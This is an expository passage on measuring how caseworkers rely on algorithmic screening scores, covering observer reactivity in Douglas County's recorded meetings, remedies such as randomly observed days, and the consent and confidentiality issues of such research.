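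*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. One of the designs asked participants to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, and participants tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. An agency that made every screener use such a design might therefore help its most reflective staff most and annoy many of the others.

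Researchers using the two-stage design ask for a first judgement so that they can measure a tool's influence, but asking can reduce that influence. Suppose staff normally accept 80% of a tool's wrong outputs, but only 60% when they have to enter their own decision first. A study that always asks for a first decision will report 60%, and readers can't work out the 80% figure from its data.

To measure the effect of the first-decision box, researchers can show it in a random half of cases and compare the final decisions in the two halves. If decisions match the score in 85% of cases without the box and 80% with it, the box lowered agreement by about five points. An agency that keeps the box permanently needs this check less, because it is then measuring its normal practice, as Douglas County would be.

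### The camera in Douglas County

The teams in Douglas County's recorded screening meetings knew that researchers would analyse their conversations. When one caseworker asked whether the recording was part of the research, another replied, "this is why they're watching us."

Eiermann and colleagues accept that the camera could have biased their findings, but give two reasons to think the bias was small. Caseworkers did not know what questions the researchers would use the recordings to answer. The caseworkers also chatted about their personal interests to lighten difficult discussions, which made selective self-censorship seem unlikely.

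Neither reason is strong. The teams may not have known the exact questions, but the county had just introduced the tool and was randomly giving some teams access, so they could easily guess that the study was about the score. People can also talk freely about their weekend while being careful about how they handle a case. Better evidence comes from elsewhere in the transcripts, where caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials and did not know which records the tool used. People trying to impress researchers would probably not have admitted this.

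If the camera made teams pay more attention to the score, the score probably changed even fewer decisions in ordinary meetings than the two it changed in the recorded ones. If caseworkers wanted to show on camera that they could think for themselves, it may have changed more. The county could compare decisions on recorded and unrecorded days during the trial, but with so few recorded meetings, only a large effect would be visible.

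### Ways to reduce reactivity

The easiest remedy is to study existing logs, because researchers' presence cannot have affected decisions made last year. But the agency's routine monitoring may still have affected those decisions, since staff may have known that managers could read the logs. Logs also leave out most of what an observer would hear.

Researchers can also stay until people get used to them. Leonard and Masatu's result suggests discarding the first 10 to 15 cases for each person. If 20 screeners each take about half an hour per report, leaving out the first 15 reports from each would mean losing about 150 hours of observation.

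Staff may not get used to being observed, even over a long period. In Leurent and colleagues' study, the effect of the interviewer on recorded malaria tests did not fade steadily. The odds ratio was 1.20 in the first period, 0.76 in the second and 1.62 in the third. The hospital that Wu and colleagues studied had used open observation routinely since 2009, yet the gap was still 24 points in 2012 and 2013. Its observers made short visits of at least 20 minutes, so staff may have reacted anew to each one. They might find it easier to forget an observer who sits in the same office every day for a month.

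A third approach is to tell staff about the study but not its exact question, as Berdahl and colleagues did when they checked physicians' records. This gives people less reason to change the behaviour under study, but some may withdraw their data when they learn the purpose, as three of Berdahl's physicians did. In Almog's experiment, only one of 450 workers withdrew after the debriefing. If people with something to hide are more likely to withdraw, the remaining data will make staff behaviour look better than it was. Staff who feel deceived may also refuse to take part in the next study.

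Covert methods avoid the observer's effect most completely, but they do not suit every tool. An actor can visit a clinic with an invented cough to test a tool that works only from what a patient says. A child protection tool calculates its score from a family's real records, so researchers would have to put false records in the agency's database and make a false report. This could delay help for a real child.

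Using actors is not always more expensive than observing consultations directly. In the Benin study, a visit by a standardised patient cost about $70, and a directly observed consultation with a repeat examination cost about $74. Costs differ much more between projects. Aujla and colleagues report $60 to $150 per visit in an Indian project with about 8,000 visits, and $900 to $1,000 in a South African one with about 400. Small studies cost far more per visit because the expense of preparing cases and training actors is spread over fewer visits.

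### Observing a random subset of days

Researchers can also measure reactivity instead of trying to remove it. They send an observer on randomly chosen days and use the log to compare those days with the rest. If a county screens 20 reports a day for 200 days and sends an observer on 40 of them, researchers can compare 800 reports screened with an observer present to 3,200 screened without one.

| | Observed days | Other days |
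|---|---|---|
| Days | 40 | 160 |
| Reports | 800 | 3,200 |
| Score opened, from the log | 640 (80%) | 2,240 (70%) |
| Score discussed, from the observer's notes | 240 (30%) | Unknown |

Because the researchers chose the days at random, a clear difference is most likely due to the observer's presence. The estimated effect on opening the score is 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points.

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of days, because reports from the same day share an observer and often a team. If the daily share of scores opened has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. With only ten observed days, it would run from almost zero to about 20.

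The log can't show directly how often teams discuss the score when nobody is watching. On observed days, teams discussed 240 of the 640 scores they opened (37.5%). If they discuss the same share on other days, when they open 70% of scores, they discuss about 26% of all scores (0.375 × 70%) instead of the 30% that the observer saw. But an observer may also make teams talk more about the scores they open, in which case the true figure is below 26%.

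The method requires researchers to keep to the random schedule. In the Tanzanian study, weather and the interviewers' availability sometimes forced changes, and 26% of interviews took place on Fridays but only 11% on Thursdays. Leurent and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week but could not adjust for every reason an interviewer was absent.

For the comparison to be valid, the observer must also affect behaviour only on the days she is present. If Monday's visit makes the team more careful on Tuesday, when she is absent, use of the tool will rise on both observed and unobserved days, and the difference between them will understate her effect. Researchers can check for this by comparing the unobserved days with the months before the study began. They should avoid announcing the dates far in advance, since a supervisor might move difficult cases to another day.

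### Consent, confidentiality and discipline

Each of these remedies requires staff to accept some uncertainty about when or why someone is studying them. Aujla and colleagues recommend "in-principle consent" for standardised patients, where health workers agree to a visit without knowing when it will happen. An agency could similarly ask its staff at the start of the year to let researchers attend some meetings and read the related logs. Staff could withdraw at any time.

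Consent from staff does not cover the people whose cases they discuss. In the Tanzanian study, the heads of the facilities and all the health workers gave written consent. Patients learned about the research from leaflets, posters and the health workers, and could refuse without losing care. But a family discussed in a child protection meeting is not in the room and may not know about the report. Asking for the family's consent could reveal who made the allegation or warn a violent parent. An ethics board therefore has to decide whether the research justifies using the information without consent, and which details the researchers must remove.

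Staff need confidentiality too, and leaving out their names may not provide it. In an office with four supervisors, colleagues may recognise the speaker from a quotation attributed to "a supervisor who distrusts the score". Researchers can combine answers from several offices or leave out job titles, but either step makes the findings less precise, because readers may be unable to tell whether supervisors and screeners use a tool differently.

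Staff often fear discipline most. A caseworker who usually closes reports without opening a required score will open it if she thinks the observer might tell her manager. Before the study starts, researchers and the agency should agree in writing that managers will receive only combined results and that nobody will use research notes to assess an individual. The agreement also needs exceptions, because an observer who learns that a child is in immediate danger must report it, even if that disrupts the study. Staff should know this before they consent.

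Researchers can't promise complete secrecy, because a court may demand the recording of a meeting if a child later dies. The researchers in Douglas County must eventually destroy their recordings, which reduces that risk but prevents anyone from checking them later.

Wu and colleagues advise hospitals to use open observation of hand hygiene mainly to give staff feedback, and not to compare occupations, wards or hospitals. An agency could likewise use an observer to help screeners understand a score. If it then ranked the screeners by how often they opened the score while the observer was present, the ranking would partly reflect how strongly they react to being watched. Managers may still be tempted to use the same observations for research and supervision, because observing staff twice is expensive.
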